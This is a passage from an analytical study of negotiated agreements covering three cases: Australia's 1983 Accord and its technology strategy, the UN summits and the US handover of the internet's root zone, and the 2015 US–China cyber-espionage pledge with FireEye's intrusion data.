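The Accord was an agreement on wages, prices and public spending between the Labor Party and the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation. Employers were not a party to it. Labor and the ACTU concluded it in February 1983, a month before the election that made Bob Hawke, a former ACTU president, prime minister. According to Humphrys's *Halcyon Days?*, the unions promised to moderate their wage claims. In return, a Labor government would keep wages in line with inflation, make taxes more progressive, spend more on welfare and services, and use industry policy to create jobs.

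Humphrys concludes that the Accord would have been impossible without the support of the Amalgamated Metal Workers' Union, which makes the union a decisive party even though the ACTU signed the agreement. The metal workers had the largest and most powerful union of the 1970s, and its gains often spread to other workers because the tribunals used a metal fitter's pay as a benchmark.

The metalworkers had gained a lot from strikes and had little need of a national deal until strikes stopped being a workable alternative. The recession of 1981 destroyed 80,000 jobs in metal manufacturing, and the recovery restored only 35,000. Another slump in 1982 destroyed a further 100,000 in metals and engineering. The union's leaders no longer believed they could win these jobs back one workplace at a time. The Accord also offered them national economic planning, which they had been arguing for since the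 late 1970s.

### What the April summit changed

The National Economic Summit met at Parliament House from 11 to 14 April, with delegates from government, unions, business and welfare organisations. Humphrys argues that the summit got business to consent to the Accord after it had already been agreed. Employers accepted a return to centralised wage fixing, in which a national tribunal sets pay increases, on the understanding that real wages would rise only gradually as profits recovered.

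The summit's communiqué was weaker than the Accord on prices and less candid about taxation. It did not clearly support pay rises to match the cost of living, and it left restraint voluntary for people whose incomes were not set by a tribunal. Tom McDonald, a building union official, thought the Accord was mainly meant to protect living standards and the communiqué to restore profitability. Some left-wing unions answered that only the Accord was binding. John Halfpenny, the metalworkers' secretary in Victoria, said the summit represented "consensus about very little more than shadows".

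*Speech by the Prime Minister, ACTU Congress* (PM Transcripts, 1983), Hawke's account to the unions in September, shows that the government acted on parts of both texts. It stayed close to the Accord on wages, asking the national tribunal to raise pay in line with inflation every six months if unions made no extra claims. It followed the summit on dividends, executive salaries and professional fees, only writing to companies and professional associations to ask for restraint. It also set up an Economic Planning Advisory Council, as the summit had requested, which gave business and welfare groups a regular seat beside the unions.

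The summit therefore changed the bargain on points that mattered to business. The government also departed from the Accord on its own authority when its 1983 budget raised many indirect taxes, which fall more heavily on people with low incomes.

The unions' side of the bargain soon came under strain as well. Although the ACTU had signed the Accord, building unions struck within weeks of the summit for an extra A$40 a week and a 36-hour week, according to a May 1983 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. In September Hawke told the ACTU congress that any union unwilling to give up extra claims should not get the national pay increase. A union that broke the Accord could be penalised because a tribunal decided everyone's wages, but no comparable body could penalise a company for neglecting research.

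### The steel plan

Steel was the other subject of hard bargaining. BHP dominated Australian steelmaking, and Hawke later recalled, in a speech kept by PM Transcripts, that the industry had faced closure, which would have devastated Newcastle. Stephen (1983), in *Governor-General's Speech Opening Parliament*, told members on 21 April that the government was already consulting on a long-term plan.

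While the talks were still going on, Hawke described the intended exchange in a statement in PM Transcripts. The government would provide assistance, and both the government and BHP would give undertakings on productivity, technology, pricing and job security. The unions had to accept that some jobs would be lost. According to a newspaper abstract in Trove, Australia's newspaper archive, the ACTU generally supported the plan but pressed for a change in its tariff provisions.

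The best-known early figures for the plan are unreliable. In June the American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said after meeting Hawke that Australia would put A$100 million into steel and get A$2.4 billion of investment. Hawke replied that Moynihan had misunderstood him, according to The Press' *B.H.P. aid under discussion, says Hawke* (1983).

Steel was well suited to a private bargain because it involved one main company, a few unions and one government, and each could wreck the plan by refusing. They also had different things to trade. BHP could invest, the government could support the industry against imports, and the unions could accept change in the steelworks. This is the sort of issue linkage that Elster found in the Spanish constitution, but within a single industry.

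### Three days in Canberra

The National Technology Conference, held from 26 to 28 September, was the idea of Barry Jones, the minister for science and technology. Jones had written *Sleepers, Wake!*, a well-known book about the effects of technological change. The Press' *N.Z. may join discussion* (1983) reported in June that he planned to invite 120 people, including Hawke, federal and state ministers, unions in industries that used new technology, banks, large manufacturers, small high-technology firms, universities, scientific academies and professional associations. New Zealand's science minister also attended and proposed joint work on turning coal into liquid fuel, according to Papers Past's *Scientific co-operation urged*.

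Jones wanted to give Australians a "shock of recognition" about how far behind they were. His official account in *Science and Technology Statement 1983-84* (Jones, 1984) also lists eight objectives, including encouraging companies to do more research, working out what skills people would need, considering whether new industries should get selective help, and dividing the work between federal and state governments. A major goal was to move towards a national technology strategy.

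In his opening speech, Hawke said that Australia spent 1.03% of its gross domestic product on research and development (PM Transcripts, *Speech by the Prime Minister, Conference on Technology*, 1983). Business carried out about a fifth of that work in 1979, compared with more than 40% in most advanced economies. By one measure, Australia produced 2% of the world's scientific knowledge, but it had only 0.7% of the patents and 0.3% of technology-intensive exports among OECD countries. Hawke called this record "pathetic". He blamed universities that were isolated from industry, companies that did too little research and governments that had protected manufacturers from competition.

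Much of the speech was about jobs. Hawke accepted that new machines often displaced workers directly and argued that the whole community should bear part of the cost. He expected women to be among the worst affected because many worked in clerical, sales and service jobs and few had technical qualifications. Women made up less than 2% of engineering graduates.

The ACTU's spokesman, Ken McLeod, told the conference that introducing new technology without examining its effect on employment was a recipe for economic disaster, according to the *Canberra Times* abstracts in Trove. The minister for employment and industrial relations told delegates that companies could gain a great deal by consulting their workers.

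Hawke offered the steel package as an example of how to proceed. He said the parties had consulted extensively and recognised that some jobs would go, and that the industry had agreed it needed to invest in new technology. The package was an odd model for this audience because it rested on government assistance to one industry, and in the same speech he asked scientists to think carefully before demanding high protection for new Australian products. The steel negotiation had also worked because so few parties were involved, so 120 people from dozens of industries could not copy it.

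### Which decisions came from the conference

Several measures that Hawke and Jones associated with the conference were already under way when it opened.

| Measure | Timing | Connection with the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Larger grants for industrial research | 1983–84 budget | Decided beforehand |
| Tax relief for investors in new technology companies | Announced about two weeks before | Based on the work of a committee of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences |
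| Sirotech, a company to help industry use the national science agency's research | Funded in the 1983–84 budget | Announced at the conference |
| A duty on employers to consult workers about new technology | Government support stated by 12 September | Argued in a case before the wage tribunal |
| Draft National Technology Strategy | April 1984 | Based on the conference's discussions |
| 150% tax deduction for company research | In force from 1 July 1985 | Unclear; the government had promised research incentives in April 1983 |

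The duty to consult is the best evidence that a question on the conference's agenda had moved to another forum. It was the closest thing to a binding rule on how employers introduced technology, and the unions and the government were already pursuing it in a body that could impose it. Delegates in Canberra could repeat the case for consultation but could not require it.

Technology companies got their money through the tax relief, which was meant to raise about A$140 million for risky ventures, and the grants scheme, which grew by more than 30%, to over A$71 million. Both measures came from the budget and an expert committee, so neither the Accord nor the steel talks had taken them away from the conference.

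Jones judged that the conference had encouraged dialogue and attracted media attention, and he hoped that consensus would follow. He admitted that it was "not so successful" in producing the shock he wanted. The media attention was not entirely new, since his department said the media had discovered the subject during the election campaign six months earlier.

### From conference to discussion draft

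The draft strategy was the conference's main product. Jones's department released it in April 1984, and he tabled it in parliament on 8 May. It called for much more private research and a shift towards higher-value goods and services. But it had no official force. Proposals would go to the government for a decision only after public comment.

Jones (1985), in *Science and Technology Statement 1984-85*, counts more than 250 written responses to the draft from business, unions, universities, government bodies and public interest groups. Academics also commented, including Midgley and Roberts (1984), who assessed the draft in *The Case for User-Oriented Innovation* against research on how new products develop and spread. The department revised the text extensively, so outsiders had a real chance to influence it, but the document did not yet commit anyone to anything.

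By then Jones had lost much of his authority over technology policy. After the December 1984 election, the government moved technology development, including the research grants scheme, to a new Department of Industry, Technology and Commerce under John Button, who had handled the steel plan. Jones kept science and, according to a list of ministers in PM Transcripts, also assisted the industry minister, which connected him to technology policy without giving him control of it.

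The revised draft appeared in May 1985. It contained policy conclusions and priority actions under four objectives, one of which was a fair distribution of the costs and benefits of new technology. The government sent it to a task force on longer-term economic growth. That November, Jones (1985) described the draft strategy in *Science and Technology Statement 1985-86* as a guide for policy and a "valuable reference source". After two years of consultation, he was to take up the issues it raised in tripartite talks between government, industry and unions, the same three groups Hawke had praised in his opening speech.

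### Why the strategy stalled

The case for displacement rests on that last step and on the contrast with wages and steel. Ministers negotiated with unions and BHP because they had something to withhold, which most of the conference's participants did not. Hawke's *Speech to the Confederation of Australian Industry* (PM Transcripts, December 1983) discusses at some length new technology and the need for employers, unions and government to consult about it, but mentions neither the conference nor a strategy. A single speech to employers is weak evidence, but Hawke gave it barely two months after opening the conference.

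The Accord also contained promises on industry policy, but the government honoured it mainly on wages. Humphrys reports that the metalworkers were already complaining in June 1983 of the government's "lack of enthusiasm" for the industry promises. This counts against the explanation that the private bargain took over the strategy's subject, because industry planning did poorly whether it came from a private deal or a public conference.

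Jones's weak position is better documented. He sponsored the strategy, and the government removed the relevant programmes from his department in a reorganisation while the strategy was still in draft. This can explain why the revised version had no powerful minister behind it, but not why the first draft went out for comment without any commitment from the cabinet eight months before the reorganisation. The reorganisation may also have reflected senior ministers' wish to bring technology policy closer to industry, which would make it as much a result of the strategy's weakness as a cause.

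The recession is a poor explanation for the technology strategy's difficulties. Hawke told employers in December 1983 that output was growing strongly again and that employment had been rising since the summit. Jones reported that federal support for research was at its highest level ever. The slump helped the Accord, by bringing the metalworkers into negotiations, more than it hurt the technology strategy.

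The Treasury plausibly opposed a national strategy, since it implied spending when the government was trying to limit its borrowing. Jones's prefaces to his annual statements do not mention any opposition, but a minister would be unlikely to air a dispute with the Treasury in an official publication. The published record cannot show whether senior ministers rejected the strategy, and if so on whose advice, or simply did not act on it. Cabinet papers and departmental advice would be better evidence.

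Jones insisted that the main problem was too little research by private companies, whose research funding had fallen from 0.4% to 0.2% of gross domestic product in the mid-1970s and stayed there. In nine richer or more industrialised countries he listed, it was between 0.8% and 1.8%. Any minister would also have had difficulty solving this problem through a bargain, because thousands of firms would have had to change their plans and no employers' association could promise that they would. The ACTU, by contrast, could promise wage restraint, and BHP could promise to invest in its own steelworks. The 1985 tax deduction did not depend on such a promise, because each company could decide for itself whether to do the research and claim the deduction.

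## Internet governance: the UN summits and control of the domain name system, 2003–2025

The United States got its way at the UN's internet summits without bargaining because it already controlled the internet's central list of domains, and other governments wanted a share in running it. Many of them hoped to end American control at the Tunis summit in November 2005, but they got a discussion forum and the United States kept control of the list. In 2014 it announced that it would give up this control, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took over, and in 2016 it did so.

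### The root zone and the American contract

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A lookup starts from the root zone file, which lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .de, and the servers that hold its records. Whoever controls the file can add or remove a top-level domain or give it to a new manager.

The Clinton administration wanted a private body to run this system. In November 1998 the Commerce Department approved a new non-profit corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Under a contract with the department, ICANN carried out the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. It processed changes to the root zone, distributed blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries and kept the lists of technical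 codes that internet standards rely on.

ICANN checked each request to change the root zone, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) authorised it, and the American company Verisign edited the file. The contract gave the NTIA more power than the "procedural" role it described, because the agency could give ICANN's work to somebody else. In March 2012 it turned down ICANN's bid for a new contract, and it accepted a revised bid only in July.

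Other governments could have set up a rival root, but then the same domain name might have led to different sites in different countries. Officials in Tunis warned of such a break-up, according to Dawn's *US-EU spat could break up Web* (2005). A rival root was a poor alternative to an agreement, especially for whoever left first, because most of the network would have stayed with the existing root. The United States was therefore the decisive party, and it was content with the existing arrangement.

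### Four models and an American refusal

The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis two years later. Governments in Geneva disagreed about who should run the internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group. Its forty members came from governments, companies and civil society, and took part as individuals on an equal footing. The United States stayed out so that it would not have to agree to the final report, according to the news service IP-Watch.

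The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) listed "unilateral control by the United States Government" among the highest-priority problems. Its members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role and that the world needed a new forum for discussing the internet. They left open who should take over from the Commerce Department and offered four models.

| Model | Who would oversee ICANN | Companies and civil society |
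|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN | Advisers to the council |
| 2 | No new body, though governments might get a stronger advisory role inside ICANN | Equal members of the new forum |
| 3 | An International Internet Council led by governments | Advisers to the council |
| 4 | A committee appointed by a government-led policy council | Companies would lead a reformed ICANN linked to the UN; both groups would observe the policy council and join a separate forum as equals |

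Three of the models would have moved oversight to governments as a group. The discussion forum was compatible with all four, which helps explain why it survived the negotiations.

The US government stated its position before the report appeared. In NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005), dated 30 June, it pledged to "maintain its historic role in authorizing changes or modifications" to the root zone. It accepted that governments had a legitimate interest in their own country domains, such as .fr, and favoured continued discussion in several forums. The Internet Governance Project's *The Future US Role in Internet Governance* (2005), written by a group of academics, welcomed the statement as a formal account of existing policy but argued that the debate had already moved on.

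The principles are hard to reconcile with the 1998 policy, which had promised a transition to private management, because they set no date for ending the American role. Yet less than a year later the NTIA (2006) asked for comments on "the continuation of the transition". The two positions are consistent if the US government was willing to hand the system to private organisations eventually but not to share it with other governments in the meantime.

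### The European proposal and the American response

The European Union had supported the existing system. In August the European Union (2005) called for a "new cooperation model" in fairly general terms. On 28 September, near the end of a preparatory meeting in Geneva, it tabled a bolder version, which the summit's organisers reported as a "radical shift" in ITU's *Cracks appear in Fortress Internet* (2005). (The ITU is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.)

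The European Union's *Proposal for addition to Chair's paper Sub-Com A internet Governance* (2005) would have had governments agree on principles for allocating numerical addresses, settling disputes and changing the root zone, but take no part in daily operations. In a cable that Scoop published as *WSIS PrepCom III Meets in Geneva; Leaves Key Issues Unresolved*, American diplomats told Washington that the proposal would transfer much of the internet's technical and political management to an intergovernmental body. That was an exaggeration, but the proposal did cover the procedures for changing the root zone, which the NTIA controlled.

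Iran, Cuba, Brazil, China and Saudi Arabia promptly backed the EU. Argentina, supported by Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and others, suggested improving the existing institutions and adding a forum for public policy, and the Americans expressed interest. The committee's chairman tried to combine the proposals. Under his draft, which the ITU published, governments would have worked toward a "phased transition" to a new model that could cover root zone procedures.

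On 7 November, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to Jack Straw, the foreign secretary of Britain, which held the EU presidency. They objected to "a new structure of intergovernmental control" and asked the EU to reconsider. McCarthy (2005), in *Read the letter that won the internet governance battle*, reported that European diplomats privately admitted the letter had a significant effect. JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) is more cautious, and its first sentence says only that the letter "may have been" instrumental.

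Hendon, the EU's lead negotiator, writes in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation* that the letter had no effect on the people doing the negotiating and that no British minister or senior official ever mentioned it to him. His account is good evidence about the negotiators but weaker evidence about the governments in European capitals. By the time he reached Tunis, the member states' ambassadors in Brussels had allowed his delegation to settle for less than it had asked for in September. American pressure could have affected that decision without his knowing.

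### Two days in Tunis

The last round of negotiations began on Sunday 13 November, three days before the summit. By Monday lunchtime the EU delegates saw no way to reach an agreement. Hendon decided that their only chance was wording that no country had proposed and that each could interpret in its own way, and he came up with "enhanced cooperation".

A colleague drafted half a page proposing that governments should be able to influence public policy, that the organisations that ran the internet should create the means for this, and that a new forum should bring in companies and civil society. The British delegates showed the text to the Americans and sounded out Brazil, which spoke informally for the governments seeking intergovernmental control. Both said they could possibly accept it. Hendon read it out to the committee of about 500 people only after both had replied.

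The committee worked on the text that evening and through Tuesday, and agreed late at night. Iran was the last to withdraw its reservation. Hendon no longer has his half-page, but he remembers the chairman's compromise as largely the EU's text with some improvements. So a few delegations privately settled the outline, and the forum then amended it. The result resembles Argentina's proposal more than the EU's September position.

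### What the Tunis Agenda changed

WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) did not transfer the NTIA's authority, end the IANA contract or put ICANN under an international body. It omitted the phased transition that had been in the September draft, and the governments at WSIS recognised that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively". On 16 November, the day after the deal, the US House of Representatives (2005) resolved that the Commerce Department should keep its oversight of ICANN and that the main root server should stay in the United States. The Congressional Record's *Expressing the Sense of the Congress Regarding Oversight of the Internet Corporation* (2005) lists 423 votes in favour.

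Other governments gained some principles. Under the Agenda, states have a sovereign right to set public policy on internet issues, and all governments have an equal role in international internet governance. The Agenda also rules out interference in another country's country-code domain, a principle Washington had already partly accepted in June. "Enhanced cooperation" was supposed to put the equal role into practice, but two UN working groups that met between 2013 and 2018 failed to agree on recommendations for it.

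WSIS's main creation was the Internet Governance Forum, an annual multi-stakeholder meeting. Its participants may discuss any public issue related to the internet, including the domain name system, and may make recommendations "where appropriate". But WSIS made the process non-binding and gave the forum no oversight function and no part in technical operations, so the forum could set an agenda but could not write rules for ICANN or force the US government to respond.

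### Why Washington changed its position

In 2009 the Commerce Department loosened its supervision of ICANN by replacing their general agreement with one that relied on outside reviews, but it kept the IANA contract.

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed surveillance on a huge scale. After the disclosures, other governments no longer trusted the United States as a neutral caretaker of the root zone, although controlling it had not helped the agency to spy, because the root zone file contains no private communications.

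On 7 October the leaders of ICANN, the regional address registries, the standards-writing Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and several other technical organisations met in Montevideo. In a statement, they expressed concern about the surveillance, called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions, and asked that all stakeholders, including all governments, take part on an equal footing. The US government had claimed in 2005 to be protecting the system that these organisations ran, but they now wanted it to give up its control.

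Two days later ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, met Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose communications the surveillance had targeted. Brazil then announced a global meeting on internet governance, later called NETmundial, for April 2014. ICANN was also pursuing its own interest. The internet scholar Milton Mueller said in CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) that ICANN wanted autonomy, like any other organisation, and that others would have to keep it in check.

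When the NTIA announced its withdrawal on 14 March 2014, it said that the American role had always been temporary, that ICANN had matured and that international support for multi-stakeholder governance was growing. It did not mention Snowden. The loss of trust and the Montevideo statement explain the timing better than the policy of 1998, which can explain why Washington was prepared to leave but not why it chose 2014 after letting earlier opportunities pass. ICANN was to meet in Singapore later that month, and the Internet Commerce Association's *U.S. Plans to Relinquish IANA Contract in 2015* (2014) notes that the events begun in Montevideo were already expected to dominate the meeting. NETmundial was less than six weeks away, and Washington plausibly wanted to publish its terms before others proposed theirs.

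### Washington's conditions and the drafters' plan

The NTIA asked ICANN to convene the drafting and required broad community support for the result. It also set four principles. The plan had to support the multi-stakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of users of the IANA services, and keep the internet open. Above all, the agency would not accept a solution led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation. This condition excluded three of the four models of 2005 before drafting began. Congress was unlikely to allow anything else. A compilation by ICANN (2014) includes a statement that "under no circumstances" should the contract pass to a government.

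NETmundial met in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April. In their closing statement, participants welcomed the American decision, asked for discussion to extend beyond ICANN's usual community, and asked for policy to be kept separate from technical operations. They had no say over the US government's conditions. The later plan did separate policy from operations, but ICANN's customers had their own reasons for wanting this.

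A coordinating group of thirty people collected three proposals, one each from the communities concerned with names, numerical addresses and technical standards. Another group worked on ICANN's accountability. ICANN sent the combined plan to the US government in March 2016.

| Subject | Set by Washington in March 2014 | Settled by the drafters |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of root zone changes | No government-led successor | The routine approval step disappears |
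| Who does the work | ICANN convenes the talks | A separate ICANN subsidiary, which its customers can replace |
| Quality of service | Must meet customers' needs | Contracts, performance targets and a customers' committee |
| ICANN's accountability | Not among the four principles | The community can remove directors and reject budgets |
| Timing | Contract expires in September 2015 | Work takes a further year |

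The accountability measures are the clearest sign that the drafters had real influence. Many participants feared that ICANN would answer to nobody once the contract ended, and insisted that the transition include new powers over its board. The NTIA accepted that the two were linked and waited for both parts of the plan.

Governments had less success. They disagreed about how easily ICANN's board should be able to reject their advice, and their committee in ICANN neither endorsed the accountability proposals as a whole nor objected to them. The NTIA approved the plan in June 2016. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract lapsed at the end of September. ICANN is still a Californian corporation subject to American courts, and the Commerce Department kept a separate agreement with Verisign over the .com domain.

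### The 2025 review

Twenty years after Tunis, the UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results and adopted an outcome document by consensus on 17 December 2025, as the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* records. The Internet Governance Forum had depended on temporary mandates, renewed in 2010 and 2015. It is now a permanent UN forum, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, but this status gives its organisers no power over ICANN or governments.

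The old positions had moved little by the closing session. According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), the American delegate had "serious reservations" about a standard that would legitimise international governance of the internet. The United States dissociated itself from several provisions but did not call for a vote. Developing countries complained that the document did not recognise their different responsibilities and capacities, and enhanced cooperation was still undefined. The next high-level review is due in 2035.

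### Whether the forum made a difference

On one reading, the forum was powerless and gave other governments a concession to show at home while the United States kept control for another decade. At the time, Willie Currie of the civil society network APC attributed the result to the balance of power between states. Later events largely support him. The United States withdrew after a surveillance scandal and a revolt by the technical organisations, and it ruled out the intergovernmental control that many governments had sought in Tunis.

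The summit may even have delayed the transition. Washington planned in 1998 to step back, and it made its open-ended claim to the root zone only when the working group was about to report. Fear of a UN takeover would have given it a reason to keep the contract. But American officials had already postponed the handover before the summit took up the subject, so this is only a possibility.

The alternative reading is that the Internet Governance Forum kept attention on the issue until the decisive party changed its mind. The civil society coalition Best Bits wrote in 2014 that the role of a single government had caused concern for more than a decade. Organisers left the control of domain names off the main programme at the forum's first meeting, in Athens in 2006, but it became a main theme in Rio de Janeiro a year later. Governments also kept raising the complaint at ITU conferences, where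 they could negotiate treaties, so the forum was not solely responsible for keeping attention on it.

The forum's more distinctive contribution was probably to make the multi-stakeholder model respectable. The NTIA cited the forum's "continued success" as a sign of support for that model, which was convenient praise, since the forum had no power and had never threatened the American position. But Washington needed to hand the system to somebody other than governments, and officials, engineers and campaigners had become used to working together on the subject through years of meetings. Those meetings helped prepare for a transfer only in a weak sense, since Snowden's disclosures and the Montevideo statement would very probably have put pressure on Washington anyway. Without the forum, though, it might have been harder to present a transfer to private organisations as an answer to other governments'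 complaints.

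## Cyber espionage: the 2015 US–China agreement and the UN talks

The United States could keep control of the root zone by refusing to give it up, but it needed the Chinese government's help to stop Chinese hackers from stealing American trade secrets. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Two months earlier, a UN expert group had published a list of norms for state conduct in cyberspace that did not cover commercial theft. The wording of the US–China agreement then appeared in a G20 communiqué and in agreements with other states. Break-ins by Chinese groups fell, but the decline began more than a year before the agreement, and by 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking its promise.

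### The UN expert group

The UN's Groups of Governmental Experts were temporary committees on the security of information and communications technologies, starting in 2004. The group that reported in 2015 had experts from 20 states, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. It worked by consensus and gave no seats to companies or civil society, so it was much less open than the internet summits.

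The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommends eleven voluntary norms. States should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, attack their computer emergency response teams, or knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. The rest cover matters such as supply chains, software vulnerabilities and human rights online.

Christopher Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, had already presented a norm against commercial theft to a Senate subcommittee in May 2015, along with three others. According to Just Security's *"International Cyber Stability" and the UN Group of Governmental Experts*, the United States apparently proposed only the other three to the UN group. China could have blocked the norm against commercial theft, which was aimed mainly at its own conduct. Commercial theft was also an awkward subject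 for a group whose mandate was international peace and security.

If Painter's versions match the ones the United States submitted, the group weakened them. His norm on critical infrastructure ruled out any operation that intentionally damaged it, while the UN norm rules out only operations "contrary to its obligations under international law". The experts disagreed about what those obligations were. Painter also wanted states to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime, but the UN report recommends only that they "consider how best to cooperate". It sets a firmer duty to respond when critical infrastructure is under attack.

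### The threat of sanctions

American cabinet members, intelligence chiefs and Obama had complained to their Chinese counterparts at every opportunity for several years, according to Brookings. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial cyber espionage. On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the US government to freeze the property of people responsible for serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets.

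At the end of August, the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. The sanctions would punish only commercial spying, according to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015). They left out the recent theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, because American officials regarded that as traditional intelligence work, which the United States also did and did not want to ban.

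Before his first state visit to Washington in late September, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the head of China's domestic security commission, for talks. Fortune (2015) relays reports that the two sides reached "substantial agreement" in an all-night meeting and that the Americans shelved the sanctions to avoid spoiling the visit. The reports come from anonymous officials, but the timing also suggests a trade. China made its promise within weeks of learning that sanctions might coincide with Xi's visit, after years of complaints had produced none.

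Obama announced a "common understanding" with Xi on 25 September but still threatened to sanction hackers who persisted (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

### What the two presidents agreed

The main promise, set out in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit, was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Both remained free to spy for political and military purposes.

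They also agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime twice a year, with a hotline for problems that arose when one side asked the other for help. A separate group of senior experts would discuss norms. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publicly acknowledged the same terms in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

Both governments welcomed the UN report, but their own agreement went further. Its clause on cybercrime investigations follows Painter's draft almost word for word, without the UN group's looser phrasing. In private talks, the United States therefore got China to accept the norm that Washington had apparently withheld from the UN group, as well as a firmer version of a norm the group had weakened.

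The ministers were to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests. The agreement gave nobody the job of deciding whether a theft had taken place, and it set no penalty. Slow detection made the bargain fragile, as in the ten-party example. A victim might not notice a break-in for months, and would then have to show who had received the stolen files and why.

### How the wording travelled

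China made a similar agreement with Britain in October 2015. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the norm at their summit in Antalya, Turkey, on 15 and 16 November. The Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage* quotes Obama as saying that the United States had drafted the G20's cyber norms, and the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the summit says they built on his agreement with Xi.

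| Date | Text | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | American proposal | A state "should not conduct or knowingly support" the theft |
| September 2015 | Obama–Xi agreement | Neither government "will conduct or knowingly support" it |
| November 2015 | G20 communiqué | No country "should conduct or support" it |

All three texts describe the theft in nearly identical terms. The two presidents had turned a general norm into a promise about their own governments' conduct. The G20 (2015) restated it as a general norm, dropping the word "knowingly" but attaching no dialogue or hotline. By the displacement test, the private bargain displaced the G20 on this subject, because the forum endorsed the bargain's terms without substantive change.

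The bargain still depended on wording that American officials had written months earlier, and its main contribution was probably China's consent. The G20 adopts its communiqués by consensus, and China would have found it hard to oppose a norm that its president had accepted seven weeks before. The G20 gave other governments a text they could cite in dealing with China, and Australia used it in a joint statement with China in 2017.

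The UN's list of norms did not include this wording. Painter overstated when he told the Washington Examiner that the expert group's text embodied all the principles Secretary of State John Kerry had set out in a May speech, since the newspaper counts a ban on commercial espionage among them. The subject came up again in a later UN working group, where China made a proposal under the heading of data security. Australia's foreign affairs department, DFAT (2020), said it would welcome a separate norm against commercial theft if the language followed the G20 communiqué. But the United States, which had written that language, wanted the working group to concentrate on carrying out the existing norms, and the group did not add the new one.

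### What FireEye counted

The most detailed early evidence on compliance comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, FireEye identified 262 network compromises by these groups, 182 of them in the United States and 80 elsewhere. A compromise meant that the hackers had entered a victim's network from outside, whether or not they took anything.

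The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. It saw another drop just before the visit, which it thought the Chinese side might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its pledge, but FireEye concluded that the agreement was only "one point amongst dramatic changes" already under way.

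FireEye drew its data from its investigations for clients and from its monitoring products, so it saw more in places where it had more customers. Its chart also plots active compromises, so a long intrusion presumably counts in every month it lasts. If so, the line would fall when companies removed intruders sooner, even if hackers broke in just as often. The last few months are the least reliable, because victims had little time to discover recent break-ins before FireEye published in June 2016. Late discovery cannot explain a decline that began two years earlier.

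The study also cannot show how many of the break-ins would have violated the agreement. The agreement banned theft only if the purpose was commercial, and FireEye acknowledges that it could not determine the purpose without knowing how the thieves used the data. FireEye saw 13 groups enter corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected files from an American technology company on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. Three groups entered the networks of four firms in the semiconductor business, where FireEye saw no theft.

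### Why the intrusions fell

The 2014 indictments fit the timing best, since they came in May and the decline began around the middle of the year. The United States could not imprison the five officers while they stayed in China, but the indictments showed that American investigators could identify individual hackers and were willing to embarrass the Chinese government. FireEye also credits published reports on Chinese hacking, including its own February 2013 report on an army unit. The company had an interest in that explanation, and the 2013 report came more than a year before the decline began.

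Chinese military reform is another possible cause of the decline. Xi was centralising control of cyber operations and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, which would have made unauthorised hacking for companies riskier. In February 2014 he set up and chaired a leading group on internet security. The largest reorganisation, which put the army's cyber forces under a new Strategic Support Force, came only at the end of 2015, after most of the decline.

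Some of the fall may be due to better concealment. FireEye describes one group that, after a report exposed its tools in late 2014, replaced them and added techniques to avoid detection. But another group kept the same tools and infrastructure for two years, and FireEye found no coordinated change across the 72 groups.

Several groups also changed their targets. According to Reuters (2016), a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky saw a group that had attacked the American energy sector switch to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Better concealment would not explain this change, so at least part of the decline in the United States was probably real.

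The agreement may have helped keep the numbers low after September 2015, though it did not start the decline. FireEye's data cannot separate its effect from that of the threat of sanctions, which was also the main reason for the agreement.

### Renewed theft

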